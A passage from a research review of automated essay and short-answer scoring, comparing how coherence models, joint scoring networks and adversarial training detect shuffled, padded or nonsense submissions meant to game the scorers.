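Whether flagging 0.382% of honest essays is acceptable depends on how common shuffling is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions are shuffled versions of strong essays. The network catches 57% of shuffled essays, so it would flag 57 of these, along with about 38 honest essays. If only ten submissions were shuffled, it would flag about six of them and still about 38 honest ones. Few students would scramble a good essay, so the second case is closer to a real test. Giving every flagged essay an automatic zero would then mostly punish honest writers, unless a person read the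 essays first.

### Which parts of the design matter

Farag and colleagues also trained two altered versions of the network, each with one feature of the design changed:

| Version | QWK | PRA | TPRA | Honest essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.382% |
| Separate embeddings for each branch | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 1% |
| Essay score of zero for shuffled texts | 0.449 | – | – | – |

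Training the scorer to give shuffled texts a score of zero lowered its QWK on ordinary essays from 0.724 to 0.449, far below EASE. Farag and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of zeros in the training data. For example, if an essay has a human score of 0.9 and its four shuffled copies are labeled 0, a branch that cannot tell the five texts apart must predict the same score for all of them. The prediction that minimizes squared error is their average, 0.9/5 = 0.18. An average essay has no shuffled copies in the training data, so its prediction might stay at 0.5, and the best essays would then score below mediocre ones.

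This version has no ranking results, because the gap rule does not work when both branches learn to predict zero for shuffled text. Farag and colleagues conclude that retraining an ordinary scorer on shuffled essays isn't enough. Their experiment supports this only for the case where the best essays alone are shuffled and every shuffled copy is given a score of zero.

Using separate embeddings lowered performance much less. PRA fell by 0.029, which was not significant, and TPRA fell by a significant 0.024. The two branches in this version share nothing, yet it still ranks essays far better than the plain scorer or the network with joined outputs. Most of the improvement must therefore come from predicting coherence separately and comparing it with the essay score by a rule, while shared training adds only a little to the ranking.

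Joint training has a clearer effect on honest students. The network with separate embeddings wrongly flagged 1% of the ASAP essays, between two and three times as many as the joint network. The essays it wrongly flagged were long, averaging 426 words and 26 sentences, compared with 340 words and 19 sentences for those the joint network wrongly flagged. The shuffled texts, which are as long as the high-scoring essays they come from, averaged 306 words and 18 sentences. So the network with separate embeddings was biased against long essays, while the joint network had little or no such bias. Farag and colleagues suggest that shared embeddings capture more of a word's context, which may help with long texts. The joint network's averages are not very precise because they come from only about 50 essays.

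### Essays with middling or low scores

All the shuffled texts came from essays at the top of the marking scale. These 2,081 essays make up 16% of ASAP, and Farag and colleagues did not test the network on shuffled versions of the rest.

The gap rule should work less well on those. A coherence score cannot be lower than zero, so the gap cannot exceed the essay score. With the invented threshold of 0.50, an essay that scores 0.45 cannot be flagged even if its coherence score is zero, and one that scores 0.60 is flagged only if its coherence score is below 0.10. On the scale of 2 to 12, the network could never flag an essay that it would otherwise give fewer than 7 points.

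This limit does little harm if the aim is to stop people from getting top marks with scrambled text. It matters more when a weak writer is trying to pass. Someone whose honest essay would earn 3 points could pad it with disconnected sentences to reach 6, doubling the score without coming near the threshold. Farag and colleagues used a fixed threshold. One that varies with the essay score might help, such as a threshold that flags any essay whose coherence score is less than half of its essay score.

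### SkipFlow and coherence features without incoherent examples

A year earlier, in *SkipFlow*, Tay, Phan and colleagues (2017) had tried to make a scorer sensitive to coherence through its structure alone. SkipFlow starts from the same kind of LSTM and also averages the outputs over the essay, but it adds comparisons between outputs a fixed number of words apart. With a spacing of 100 words, it compares the outputs at words 3 and 103, 103 and 203, and 203 and 303 of a 350-word essay. These points often fall in the middle of a sentence, which Tay and colleagues accepted because an LSTM's output also carries information about the words before it.

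For two outputs *a* and *b*, the network computes

*s*(*a*, *b*) = sigmoid(*u* · tanh(*a*ᵀ*Mb* + *V*[*a* ; *b*] + *c*))

*M* is a stack of tables of learned weights, usually four to six in the best versions. Each table combines every number in *a* with every number in *b*, so the result can reflect how the two passages relate and not just what each one contains. The other letters are also learned weights. The sigmoid keeps *s* between 0 and 1. The network appends all these values, which Tay and colleagues call neural coherence features, to the averaged output and predicts the essay score from the combined list.

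SkipFlow's average QWK on ASAP was 0.764, slightly above the 0.761 that Taghipour and Ng reached by combining 20 networks. An ordinary LSTM of the same size reached 0.646 in the same experiments.

It is less clear that the extra features measure coherence. SkipFlow is trained on the same human scores and unshuffled essays as the plain scorer, so its training data would contain little that teaches a feature to respond to disorder. Tay and colleagues give another reason for the gain. The comparisons give the network access to earlier points in a long essay, which reduces how much the LSTM has to remember. Consistent with this, the features did not help a convolutional network, which has no such memory. Its QWK was 0.696 with the features and 0.708 without them.

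Tay and colleagues did not test SkipFlow on shuffled essays. When Singla and colleagues later did, nearly half of the scores that changed went up. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) found that SkipFlow depends mainly on the first 30% of an essay. This may explain the result, since shuffling changes which sentences come first and so may raise or lower the score.

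SkipFlow was trained without shuffled essays, while the coherence branch of the joint network was trained on thousands of them, all labeled zero. This difference plausibly explains why the joint network recognizes many shuffled essays while SkipFlow does not penalize them consistently, but no experiment has compared the two scorers on the same shuffled essays.

### After 2018

No other group appears to have published a replication of the joint network, and nobody appears to have published a version that replaces the LSTM scorer with a transformer such as BERT. Farag's doctoral thesis, *Neural approaches to discourse coherence* (2020), presents the same framework and reaches the same conclusion. The evidence that joint training protects against gaming therefore comes from one research group, one collection of essays and one kind of manipulation.

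Other researchers have combined scoring with tasks about sentence order, usually to make scores more accurate. In *Domain-Adaptive Neural Automated Essay Scoring*, Cao, Jin and colleagues trained a scorer jointly with two tasks that need no human marking, so that it would adapt better from one set of essays to another. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) describes these tasks as putting sentences back in order and identifying noise. Liao, Xie and Nie (2022) added coherence features to a BERT-based scorer and reported their best results on long essays. The features came from next-sentence prediction, in which BERT judges whether one sentence follows another. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) addressed manipulated essays, but it used a coherence model trained separately from the scorer.

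The closest transformer counterpart is the single-branch model in *Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training* (Cho, Jang and Yoon, 2023), a BERT scorer trained on partly scrambled essays without a coherence score or a gap rule. Farag and colleagues had shuffled the best essays, but Cho and colleagues avoided the trouble with zero labels by scrambling only essays with the lowest possible mark. They picked two points in the text at random and scrambled all the words between them. An essay with the lowest mark still deserves that mark after scrambling, so the label stays correct. Training pairs scrambled text only with the lowest mark and should not push the scorer to lower its scores for good essays in their proper order.

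They then scrambled test essays of every quality and counted how often the score fell:

| Essay prompts | A quarter of the text scrambled: ordinary training | With scrambled essays | All of the text scrambled: ordinary training | With scrambled essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 41.6% | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| 2 | 42.8% | 44.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 and 4 | 21.8% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 97.5% |
| 5 and 6 | 10.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 83.8% |

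The BERT scorer lowered its score for just over one in four fully scrambled answers to prompts 5 and 6 before the extra training, and for more than four in five after it. QWK on ordinary essays rose slightly on all six prompts, for example from 0.707 to 0.719 on the second. QWK fell when Cho and colleagues scrambled essays from the whole marking scale, which fits the poor result that Farag and colleagues had with zero labels.

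The method needs enough bottom-scoring essays. Prompt 1 has only about ten, and the improvement there was small. Prompts 7 and 8 have none, so Cho and colleagues could not use the method on the long stories, where order matters most. The results are also not comparable with those of the joint network, because scrambling words breaks the grammar of every affected sentence, which shuffling sentences does not, and because any drop in the score counts as a success, even if the essay still scores well.

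A scorer can also learn to detect shuffling first and to score essays afterwards. Mim, Inoue and colleagues (2020), in *Corruption Is Not All Bad*, did this with Longformer, a transformer for long texts. They first trained it to distinguish real essays from damaged ones, and then to predict the marks that human raters had given 1,003 essays by learners of English for organization, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the accuracy on the detection task and the mean squared error of the predicted marks, where lower is better:

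| Damage in the first stage | Detection accuracy | Error in scoring organization |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.181 |
| All sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 0.183 |
| All paragraphs shuffled | 89.0% | 0.167 |
| Four kinds of paragraph damage, to be told apart | 60.6% | 0.155 |

Longformer learned to detect shuffled sentences almost perfectly, but this did not improve its scoring of organization. Damage to the paragraphs was harder to detect, but learning to detect it did improve the scoring. Mim and colleagues think shuffled sentences teach the network little about how ideas develop from one paragraph to the next, which is much of what human raters mean by organization.

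## Does spotting shuffled sentences mean spotting incoherent writing?

Students who write incoherently rarely put their sentences in random order. They change the subject abruptly, leave out the link between two points, order paragraphs poorly, or attach a memorized passage to a few sentences of their own. Mim and colleagues found that training a network to detect shuffled sentences did not help it score organization. Other experiments compare shuffled sentences with students' incoherent writing more directly.

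### What human raters call incoherent

For *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, Lai and Tetreault (2018) collected 4,800 texts by ordinary writers: forum posts from Yahoo, business reviews from Yelp, and emails from Hillary Clinton's office and the energy company Enron. Three experienced raters judged each text's coherence as low, medium or high, and tried to ignore grammar and spelling.

Lai and Tetreault then read forum posts and Clinton emails on which all three raters agreed. Many of the incoherent ones resembled a stream of consciousness or a list of points, with few connecting words. Forum posts often strayed into a personal anecdote and never returned to the subject. Emails jumped between topics or left out information the reader needed. Lai and Tetreault concluded that reordering the sentences would not be enough to fix such texts, because they would also need rewriting.

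Even experienced raters often disagreed about coherence. Their agreement (QWK) ranged from 0.18 on the Yelp reviews to 0.39 on the forum posts, whereas the two human markers of the ASAP essays reached 0.754 on overall scores. Coherence is evidently harder to agree on than overall quality, which limits how well any model can match the ratings.

The researchers trained several models for two tasks. In the first, a model had to tell a highly coherent text from the same text with its sentences shuffled, so guessing would be right half the time. In the second, it learned from the human ratings to predict whether a new text's coherence was low, medium or high. One model was a window model like the one Farag and colleagues used. Another averaged the sentence vectors, so sentence order had no effect on its output.

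| Texts | Window model, finding the shuffle | Window model, predicting the rating | Order-blind model, predicting the rating | Always choosing the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo posts | 57.8% | 53.5% | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| Clinton emails | 89.4% | 61.0% | 58.4% | 55.5% |
| Enron emails | 88.7% | 54.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 64.6% | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

On the Clinton emails, the window model identified the shuffled text almost nine times in ten, but it predicted the human rating only 5.5 percentage points more often than always guessing the same rating would. The model that ignores sentence order came within three points of the window model on three sets of texts and did better on the fourth. Little of what these models learned about human ratings depended on sentence order.

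In a further test, closer to what a detector has to do, the models had to pick out the texts that at least two of the three raters had judged low in coherence. Lai and Tetreault measured success by F0.5, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes false alarms more than misses. The window model scored no higher than 0.146 on any set of texts. The order-blind model had the best result, 0.481 on the forum posts, which is still too low to justify using it to accuse people. Lai and Tetreault advised other researchers to stop relying on sentence ordering as a test.

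### Unrelated sentences and missing links

Lai and Tetreault trained their models separately for each task, so their results do not show whether training on shuffles carries over to other kinds of damage. In 2020, Farag and colleagues tested this with models trained on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles. They took the first two sentences of 1,871 short stories and made two damaged versions of each pair. In one, they swapped the sentences. In the other, they replaced the second sentence with the second sentence of another story, which created a simple, abrupt change of topic. For example, a man joins a gym, and the next sentence is about children who hated being dressed alike.

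The table gives the pairwise ranking accuracy (PRA) of three of the models:

| Model | Shuffled news | Sentences swapped | Second sentence replaced | Replaced, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window model | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.513 |
| Whole-document model with grammatical roles | 0.932 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Model of neighboring pairs with BERT vectors | 0.971 | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.948 |

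Two people who ranked 100 of the pairs with a replaced sentence averaged 0.945, so the change of topic was obvious to a reader. The window model performed at about chance, even after the researchers retrained its last layer on tens of thousands of such pairs, so the switch from news to stories does not explain the failure.

Farag and colleagues think that most of the models had learned grammatical patterns. For example, a text seldom begins with "she", so a swap that puts a sentence beginning with "she" first is easy to notice. Replacing the second sentence leaves the pattern intact and changes only the meaning. In a smaller set of news sentences, they changed a pronoun so that it no longer referred to anything in the previous sentence. The window model scored 0.533 on this task, and the BERT model scored 0.766. BERT's results on replaced sentences show that a stronger network can learn to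 recognize changes of topic if its training includes them.

*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) tested five coherence models on text that nobody had damaged on purpose, pairing human translations of news articles with machine translations of the same articles from 2017 and 2018. Participants in a small study confirmed that the human versions were more coherent. Two of the models were 92% and 93% accurate on shuffled news, but they ranked the human translation higher in only 49% and 43% of 20,680 pairs.

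The researchers explain that translation programs mostly worked one sentence at a time, so the sentences stay in the right order even when the links between them are lost. A model trained on shuffled sentences has learned nothing about those links. A student essay with missing links also has its sentences in order, although it won't contain the garbled wording of a poor translation. Retraining on pairs of translations raised one model from 43% to 77%, but the other four stayed between 49% and 58%. The model that reached 77% may have done so partly by recognizing garbled wording rather than incoherence.

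### Moving whole blocks

The shuffle test had become easy by 2021. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to recognize shuffled news articles. It reached 97.8% accuracy after ten minutes of training on one graphics processor. They suspected that it had learned what shuffled text looks like rather than what makes text coherent, and proposed giving the test only to models that have never trained on shuffled text.

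GPT-2, a language model from 2019, meets this condition. It estimates how probable each word is given the words before it. Laban and colleagues compared two versions of a text and labeled the one with the lower overall probability as shuffled. They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences, which produces something like an essay with its paragraphs in the wrong order.

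| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, legislation | GPT-2, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

People remained accurate with larger blocks but needed about 40% more time. GPT-2's accuracy fell almost to chance on the Reddit stories, which are probably the closest of the three to student writing. Laban and colleagues did not test people on these stories, and some informal stories may read nearly as well with their parts rearranged.

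For a window model, simple arithmetic shows why blocks are so hard to catch. The shuffled texts that Farag and colleagues made in 2018 averaged 18 sentences. An essay of that length has 18 − 3 + 1 = 16 windows of three sentences. Suppose someone divides it into three blocks of six and reverses their order, so that it now runs 13 to 18, 7 to 12, 1 to 6. Only the windows that straddle a join between blocks have changed:

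- sentences 17, 18, 7 and sentences 18, 7, 8
- sentences 11, 12, 1 and sentences 12, 1, 2

A perfect window classifier would give 0 to these four windows and 1 to the other 12, so the essay's coherence score would be 12/16 = 0.75. In general, an essay of *N* sentences in *k* blocks has *k* − 1 joins, and each join spoils at most two windows, so

coherence ≥ 1 − 2(*k* − 1) / (*N* − 2)

For an essay of 18 sentences this gives:

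| Text | Joins | Spoiled windows | Score from a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ten memorized sentences followed by eight others | 1 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Three blocks in reverse order | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Six blocks in reverse order | 5 | 10 | 0.375 |
| All sentences shuffled | up to 17 | nearly always all 16 | about 0.003 |

An honest essay with two abrupt changes of subject would also score 0.75, so no cut-off could flag the version with three reversed blocks without also flagging the honest one. Longer windows do not solve this. With windows of six sentences, the reversed essay's score would drop to 3/13, or 0.23, but so would the honest essay's if its abrupt changes came in the same places.

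The joint network would probably miss the reversed essay too. Suppose the essay branch predicts 0.80, and the coherence branch gives 0.80 to each intact window and 0 to each spoiled one. The coherence score is then 0.60, and the gap between the two scores is 0.20, below the 0.50 threshold in the earlier invented example.

An average over windows measures how many transitions between sentences are smooth. An essay's overall coherence also depends on whether its parts serve one argument and come in an order that a reader can follow. The reversed essay opens with its conclusion and ends with its introduction, yet three-quarters of its windows are faultless. An essay can drift from school uniforms to army uniforms to the cost of a war and still score a perfect 1.00 if every sentence connects with its neighbors.

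### Large language models as judges of coherence

A large language model processes the whole essay at once, so the window arithmetic does not apply to it. The evidence on how well such models judge coherence is mixed. In 2025, *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* reported tests of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on the texts that Lai and Tetreault had collected. With instructions alone, it matched the raters' label 40.9% of the time on average, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 48.6% of the time. Training on rated texts raised the model's average to 59.0%. The best system in the study, which also used entities and discourse relations, reached 63.2%. The best single model of 2018 averaged 55.7%, so accuracy on human ratings rose by only 7.5 points in seven years, while results on shuffled news came close to 100%.

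Larger models may do better. The same study cites 2023 work by Naismith and colleagues in which GPT-4's coherence ratings were comparable to those of human raters. But in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, marked 67 essays from an Italian university course and tended to score coherence too high. *EssayJudge* (2025) reports very good results on coherence for several models, though on the narrow task of marking essays that describe line charts.

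More recent work suggests that the internal numbers of a large model do reflect several kinds of incoherence, but to very different degrees. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, damaged 500 passages in nine ways and paraphrased the same passages harmlessly as a control. They measured how far each altered collection lay from ordinary human writing, in units of the normal variation between samples of human text:

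| Change to the passages | GPT-2 perplexity | Internal numbers of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Drift to another topic | 1.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | 358 |

Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, hardly distinguished topic drift from harmless paraphrasing. The internal numbers of Qwen, a much larger and newer model, distinguished all nine kinds of damage from the control, and the difference was more than four times as large for shuffling as for topic drift. These two differences are not strictly comparable, because shuffling may alter more of the text. The method also compares collections of texts, so a clear difference between two sets of 500 passages may not be visible in a single essay.

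### Weak and second-language writers

A model that recognized real incoherence would also mark down honest essays, because they contain a good deal of it. *DECOR* (2024) is a collection of sentences from essays by second-language learners, each paired with its context. In the test set, 446 of the 1,352 sentences (33%) did not fit their context. That share depends on how the compilers selected the sentences, but it is good enough for a rough calculation. A three-sentence window contains two transitions. If a third of transitions fail independently, both are sound in about 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45 of windows. A perfect judge of local coherence would then give a learner's honest essay 0.45, well below the 0.75 for a good essay with its blocks reversed.

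Taking marks off the learner's essay for incoherence may be fair, since coherence is part of good writing, but flagging the essay as an attempt to cheat would be unfair.

Little direct evidence shows how coherence models treat these writers. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* tests models on essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, but the labels are overall score levels, not coherence ratings. On one essay prompt, a Llama model trained on the text alone correctly classified 68% of the low-scoring essays, compared with 83% of the others. A low-scoring essay can only be misclassified into a higher level, so these errors favored weak writers. More than nine in ten essays on that prompt had medium or high scores, so the model had few weak essays to learn from.

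The 2018 joint network also protects weak writers, because it cannot flag an essay with a low predicted score. The writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those with strong content but poor links between sentences, a combination that seems likely among able students writing in a second language. Farag and colleagues did not report the first languages of the students whose essays the network wrongly flagged.

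### The case for a narrow defense

None of this shows that the joint network fails at its intended purpose. Farag and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they wanted to make scorers more resistant to one kind of manipulated text, grammatical sentences in an incoherent order, rather than to find the best model of coherence. If a scorer ignores order, a student can memorize impressive sentences and write them down in any sequence. A defense that catches random order forces the student to produce coherent passages, which takes more skill.

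A narrow defense can also flag fewer honest writers than a general measure of coherence. With a perfect window classifier, a fully shuffled essay scores almost 0 and the learner's essay about 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.2 would flag only the shuffled essay. A cut-off high enough to catch the essay with reversed blocks, which scores 0.75, would also flag the learner's.

Real window models are much less accurate than this, and each shuffled essay they are trained on contains only sentences from one essay on one question. Memorized sentences would come from several sources, and the window model that Farag and colleagues tested in 2020 could not distinguish an unrelated sentence from the right one. The defense is even weaker against a memorized passage kept in one piece, which ETS researchers suspected in real test responses, because such a passage meets the rest of the essay at only one or two points.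 The 2018 experiments did not include any text like this.

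## Does training on damaged essays make a scorer robust?

Adversarial training adds damaged essays, with suitable marks, to the scorer's training data. It can cover not just disorder but any damage that a program can produce, such as padding or off-topic text. The main doubt is whether a scorer trained this way resists kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

### The procedure

Developers first choose how to damage the essays. A program can shuffle sentences, repeat paragraphs, insert sentences from an encyclopedia or replace an essay with one on another subject.

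The damaged texts then need labels. Paying people to mark thousands of them would be expensive, so developers use a rule. The simplest is to give every damaged text a zero, but this is too harsh for light damage, since an essay with one irrelevant sentence deserves only a small deduction. Zero labels can also ruin a scorer's accuracy on honest essays, as happened with Farag and colleagues' scorer.

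The harm from a wrong label depends on the mixing ratio, the number of damaged texts per real one. If a scorer cannot recognize shuffling, *k* shuffled copies labeled zero lower its prediction for an essay from *y* to *y*/(1 + *k*), so a single copy halves the score. A higher ratio gives the scorer more examples to learn from, but it also lowers the scores of real essays further if the scorer fails to learn.

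A retrained scorer needs three tests. Honest essays that were not in the training data show whether retraining has made the scorer less accurate on honest writing. New essays with the same kind of damage show whether it has learned to recognize that damage. Essays with a different kind of damage show whether the protection extends to gaming that the developers did not foresee. Published studies often report only the second test.

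### A scorer with three networks and a set of trees

In *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019), Liu, Xu and Zhu trained an essay scorer against two kinds of gaming, shuffled essays and essays written for a different prompt. They did not train the part that judges quality on the zero labels given to these essays.

In the first stage, BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, the average of its word vectors from the next-to-last layer. An LSTM then processes the essay one sentence at a time, and a sigmoid turns its final output into a score between 0 and 1. The system has three such LSTMs, one each to predict quality, coherence and relevance to the essay prompt. The relevance LSTM processes the prompt's sentences before the essay's, so its final output can reflect how the two relate.

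Using the LSTM's final output worked better than averaging its outputs, unlike in Taghipour and Ng's scorer, probably because this LSTM takes one step per sentence instead of one per word.

Each damaged text goes only to the network that should recognize it:

| Text | Quality label | Coherence label | Relevance label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real essay | Human score | Human score | Human score |
| Shuffled essay | – | 0 | – |
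| Essay from another prompt | – | – | 0 |

Both networks train on a one-to-one mix. Each training batch for the coherence network has 16 real essays and a shuffled copy of each. For each prompt, the relevance network gets the *m* essays written for it and *m* essays from other prompts.

The second stage combines the three scores with handcrafted features: the number of grammar errors, essay length, the mean and variance of word and sentence length, the number of clauses and vocabulary size. A program called XGBoost uses them to build a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts essays by a few yes-or-no conditions, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. A tree might first separate essays with a coherence score below 0.15 and give them a mark near zero, then use quality and grammar to score the rest. A low coherence score can therefore override a high quality score. XGBoost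 sets the cut-offs from data, whereas Farag and colleagues fixed theirs at the average gap between two predictions.

Liu, Xu and Zhu compared the full system with two simpler versions, one that used only the quality network and one that used only the handcrafted features. For the tests with damaged essays, they added as many damaged texts as there were real ones, each with a correct score of zero. The table gives the average QWK:

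| Version | Ordinary essays | Shuffled essays added | Off-topic essays added | Both kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality network only | 0.730 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Handcrafted features only | 0.718 | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.773 (without the two defensive scores) | 0.651 | 0.883 | 0.709 |

The researchers removed the two defensive scores, coherence and relevance, for the test on ordinary essays, reasoning that ASAP contains no damaged texts. The figure of 0.773 is therefore for the scorer without its defences, and nobody measured how the defences affect the scoring of ordinary essays. One more run on ordinary essays with both scores included would have shown this.

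The researchers also do not say whether they trained the two simpler versions on damaged essays. If they did not, the comparison shows the value of the damaged examples but not of the two-stage design.

### How many damaged essays the system catches

The very low results for the simpler versions look like a collapse, but they are about what any scorer would get if it ignored the damage. Imagine a scorer that gives every honest essay exactly its human score and gives the shuffled copy the same score. If the human scores have mean μ and variance σ², its QWK on the mixed test set is

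QWK = 2σ² / (μ² + 3σ²)

With a mean of 6 and a variance of 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, this is 8/48, or 0.17, even though the scorer is perfect on honest essays.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the share of damaged essays the full system catches. If a damaged essay either gets a zero or keeps the original's score, and QWK on the honest essays is still 0.77, then a QWK of 0.651 means that the system catches about 65% of shuffled essays, and 0.883 means that it catches about 92% of off-topic ones. The average, 78%, fits reasonably well with another of the researchers' results, that more than 82% of the damaged essays scored below 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1.

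But these estimates assume that no honest essay gets a zero by mistake. If one in ten did, a QWK of 0.651 would mean that the system caught about 75% of the shuffled essays instead of 65%. The published figure fits both cases. In a real test, where nearly all essays are honest, the share of honest essays wrongly given a zero would matter far more than the catch rate.

Off-topic essays were much easier to learn to detect than shuffled ones. The relevance network needed three passes through its training data, while the coherence network needed 120. Liu, Xu and Zhu attribute this to the number of possible shuffles, which exceeds 10²² for an essay of 23 sentences. The off-topic essays were also unusually easy to spot. Answers to the second ASAP prompt discuss censorship in libraries and answers to the seventh tell a story about patience, so a model can separate them by vocabulary alone, and often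 by length alone. A memorized passage that partly fits the question would be harder to recognize.

### Damage outside the training data

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) later tested the two-stage system and four other scorers, including SkipFlow and EASE, on other kinds of damage. An earlier version of the paper, with Kumar as first author, was titled *Calling Out Bluff*. Their program can add song lyrics, political speeches, false statements or lines from Wikipedia to ASAP essays. It can also delete sentences, introduce grammatical errors or replace words with synonyms. The changes amount to 10% to 25% of an essay's length and can come at the start, in the middle or at the end.

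Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to score original and altered essays. People typically scored the altered essays three or four points lower on a ten-point scale, while the machine scorers took off at most two points and in some tests added one. Unrelated content raised the machine scores on average. The researchers conclude that no published scorer was robust to their tests.

This conclusion covers five scorers together, so we can't tell from it how much the two-stage system's training helped. But the result is plausible for that system, whose relevance network learned from essays that were either entirely on topic or entirely off topic. An essay with a quarter of unrelated text is still mostly on topic and in order, so neither defensive score has to be close to zero.

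Cho and colleagues trained and tested their BERT scorer on the same kind of damage, scrambled words, so their results don't show whether such training protects against other kinds. The closest experiments that compare several kinds of damage are in short-answer scoring.

### Nonsense in short answers

Short-answer scorers judge whether a response of a few words or sentences contains the right facts. Unlike essay scorers, they generally ignore style and organization. This makes labeling easier, because an answer with no correct content deserves a zero however fluent it is.

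Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, generated 25,000 nonsense answers to ten questions from a second ASAP collection. These were random letters or words, phrases from students' answers in random order, shuffled correct answers, or text by GPT-2. The researchers tested them on a neural network and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here relied on counts of short strings of letters and words. On average, the support vector machine gave a zero to about 77% of the nonsense answers, while the neural network did so for only 53%.

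The title quotes a random string that the older scorer accepted as fully correct. The string contains "kg", a pair of letters that occurs in good answers to a question about an experiment. One remedy is to remove short letter strings and single words from the features. With only longer phrases and answer length left, the scorer rejected every answer in most categories of nonsense. But letter strings also let a scorer recognize "bambboo" as a misspelling of "bamboo", so removing them hurts students who know the answer but spell badly. Removing the neural network's letter features helped much less, and the network still accepted a lot of nonsense.

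Features based on grammar raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points. Adversarial training worked better. Ding and colleagues added 1,000 nonsense answers to training sets of 1,278 to 1,808 real ones, and shuffled correct answers were the most useful addition. They raised the average rejection rate across all the categories of nonsense, including those the scorer had not trained on, and reduced accuracy on real answers less than the other remedies the researchers compared. A shuffled correct answer contains all the right words, so a scorer that learns to reject it has to rely on how words combine, which probably also helps it reject other jumbles of relevant words.

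They also tried two filters in front of the scorer. One rejected answers with too many strings that were not in a dictionary, and wrongly removed about 3.6% of real answers. The other rejected any answer to which a simple language model assigned zero probability. The model's vocabulary came only from the training answers, so a single unfamiliar word was enough to reject an answer, and the filter removed more than half of the real answers.

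### Two disputed citations

When Singla and colleagues proposed detectors for essay scoring in 2021, they justified the choice by stating that adversarial training had proved ineffective, citing two papers. One was the short-answer study by Ding and colleagues, but they wrote in their abstract that the countermeasures improved robustness "considerably" without solving the problem, and in their conclusion they called adversarial training the most promising of them. However, they reported its results only for the older scorer and left further work on defenses for neural networks to the future. The study therefore cannot show whether adversarial training works for neural essay scorers.

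The other citation is to *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020). Singla and colleagues describe it as work on essay scorers in which adversarial training brought no significant improvement. The paper covers seven general language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and does not involve essay scoring. Pham, Bui and colleagues also report that making a RoBERTa model more sensitive to word order improved its results on a question-answering test and on most of the language tasks.

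Another of their results is more useful for essay scoring. They shuffled the words of sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model, had classified correctly. In five of the six tasks with yes-or-no answers, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed the same. In the sixth, which was to judge whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, accuracy fell from 100% to 51%, close to the 50% that a model would get by rejecting every shuffled sentence. The same types of network responded to word order only when the labels in their training data required it. This supports the basic idea of adversarial training, which is to make the label depend on the order.

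### Uneven results from one question to the next

A defense that works on one question may do little on another. In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (KONVENS 2024), Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues measured how much the need for a defense varies, but did not test any defenses. They generated 468,000 nonsense answers to three of the ASAP short-answer questions in English, German, French and Spanish, and scored them with support vector machines.

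The Spanish scorer for the first question rejected about 95% of random phrases from general texts, but at most 32% of random phrases from students' answers. For the tenth question, the Spanish scorer rejected at most 19% of the general phrases, but almost 90% of those from students' answers. A developer who tested only one question with one kind of nonsense could conclude that a scorer needed no defense.

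Two English scorers for the tenth question had the same QWK on real answers, 0.56, but one rejected between 63% and 71% of the random phrases from general texts and the other rejected none. The scorer that rejected none had trained on 300 student answers, of which only 51 had a human score of zero. A similar scorer for the second question, with 43 zeros among its 300 answers, accepted almost everything, including answers in languages absent from its training data. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suspect that these scorers had too few wrong answers to learn from. If so, training on even crude nonsense labeled zero might help, because it would add more wrong answers.

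### Leaving one gaming strategy out

The most direct test of transfer is in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which studies ACTA, a scorer for medical examinations that uses a relative of BERT. A typical question describes a young man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked. If the closest match is similar enough, ACTA copies its mark, either correct or incorrect.

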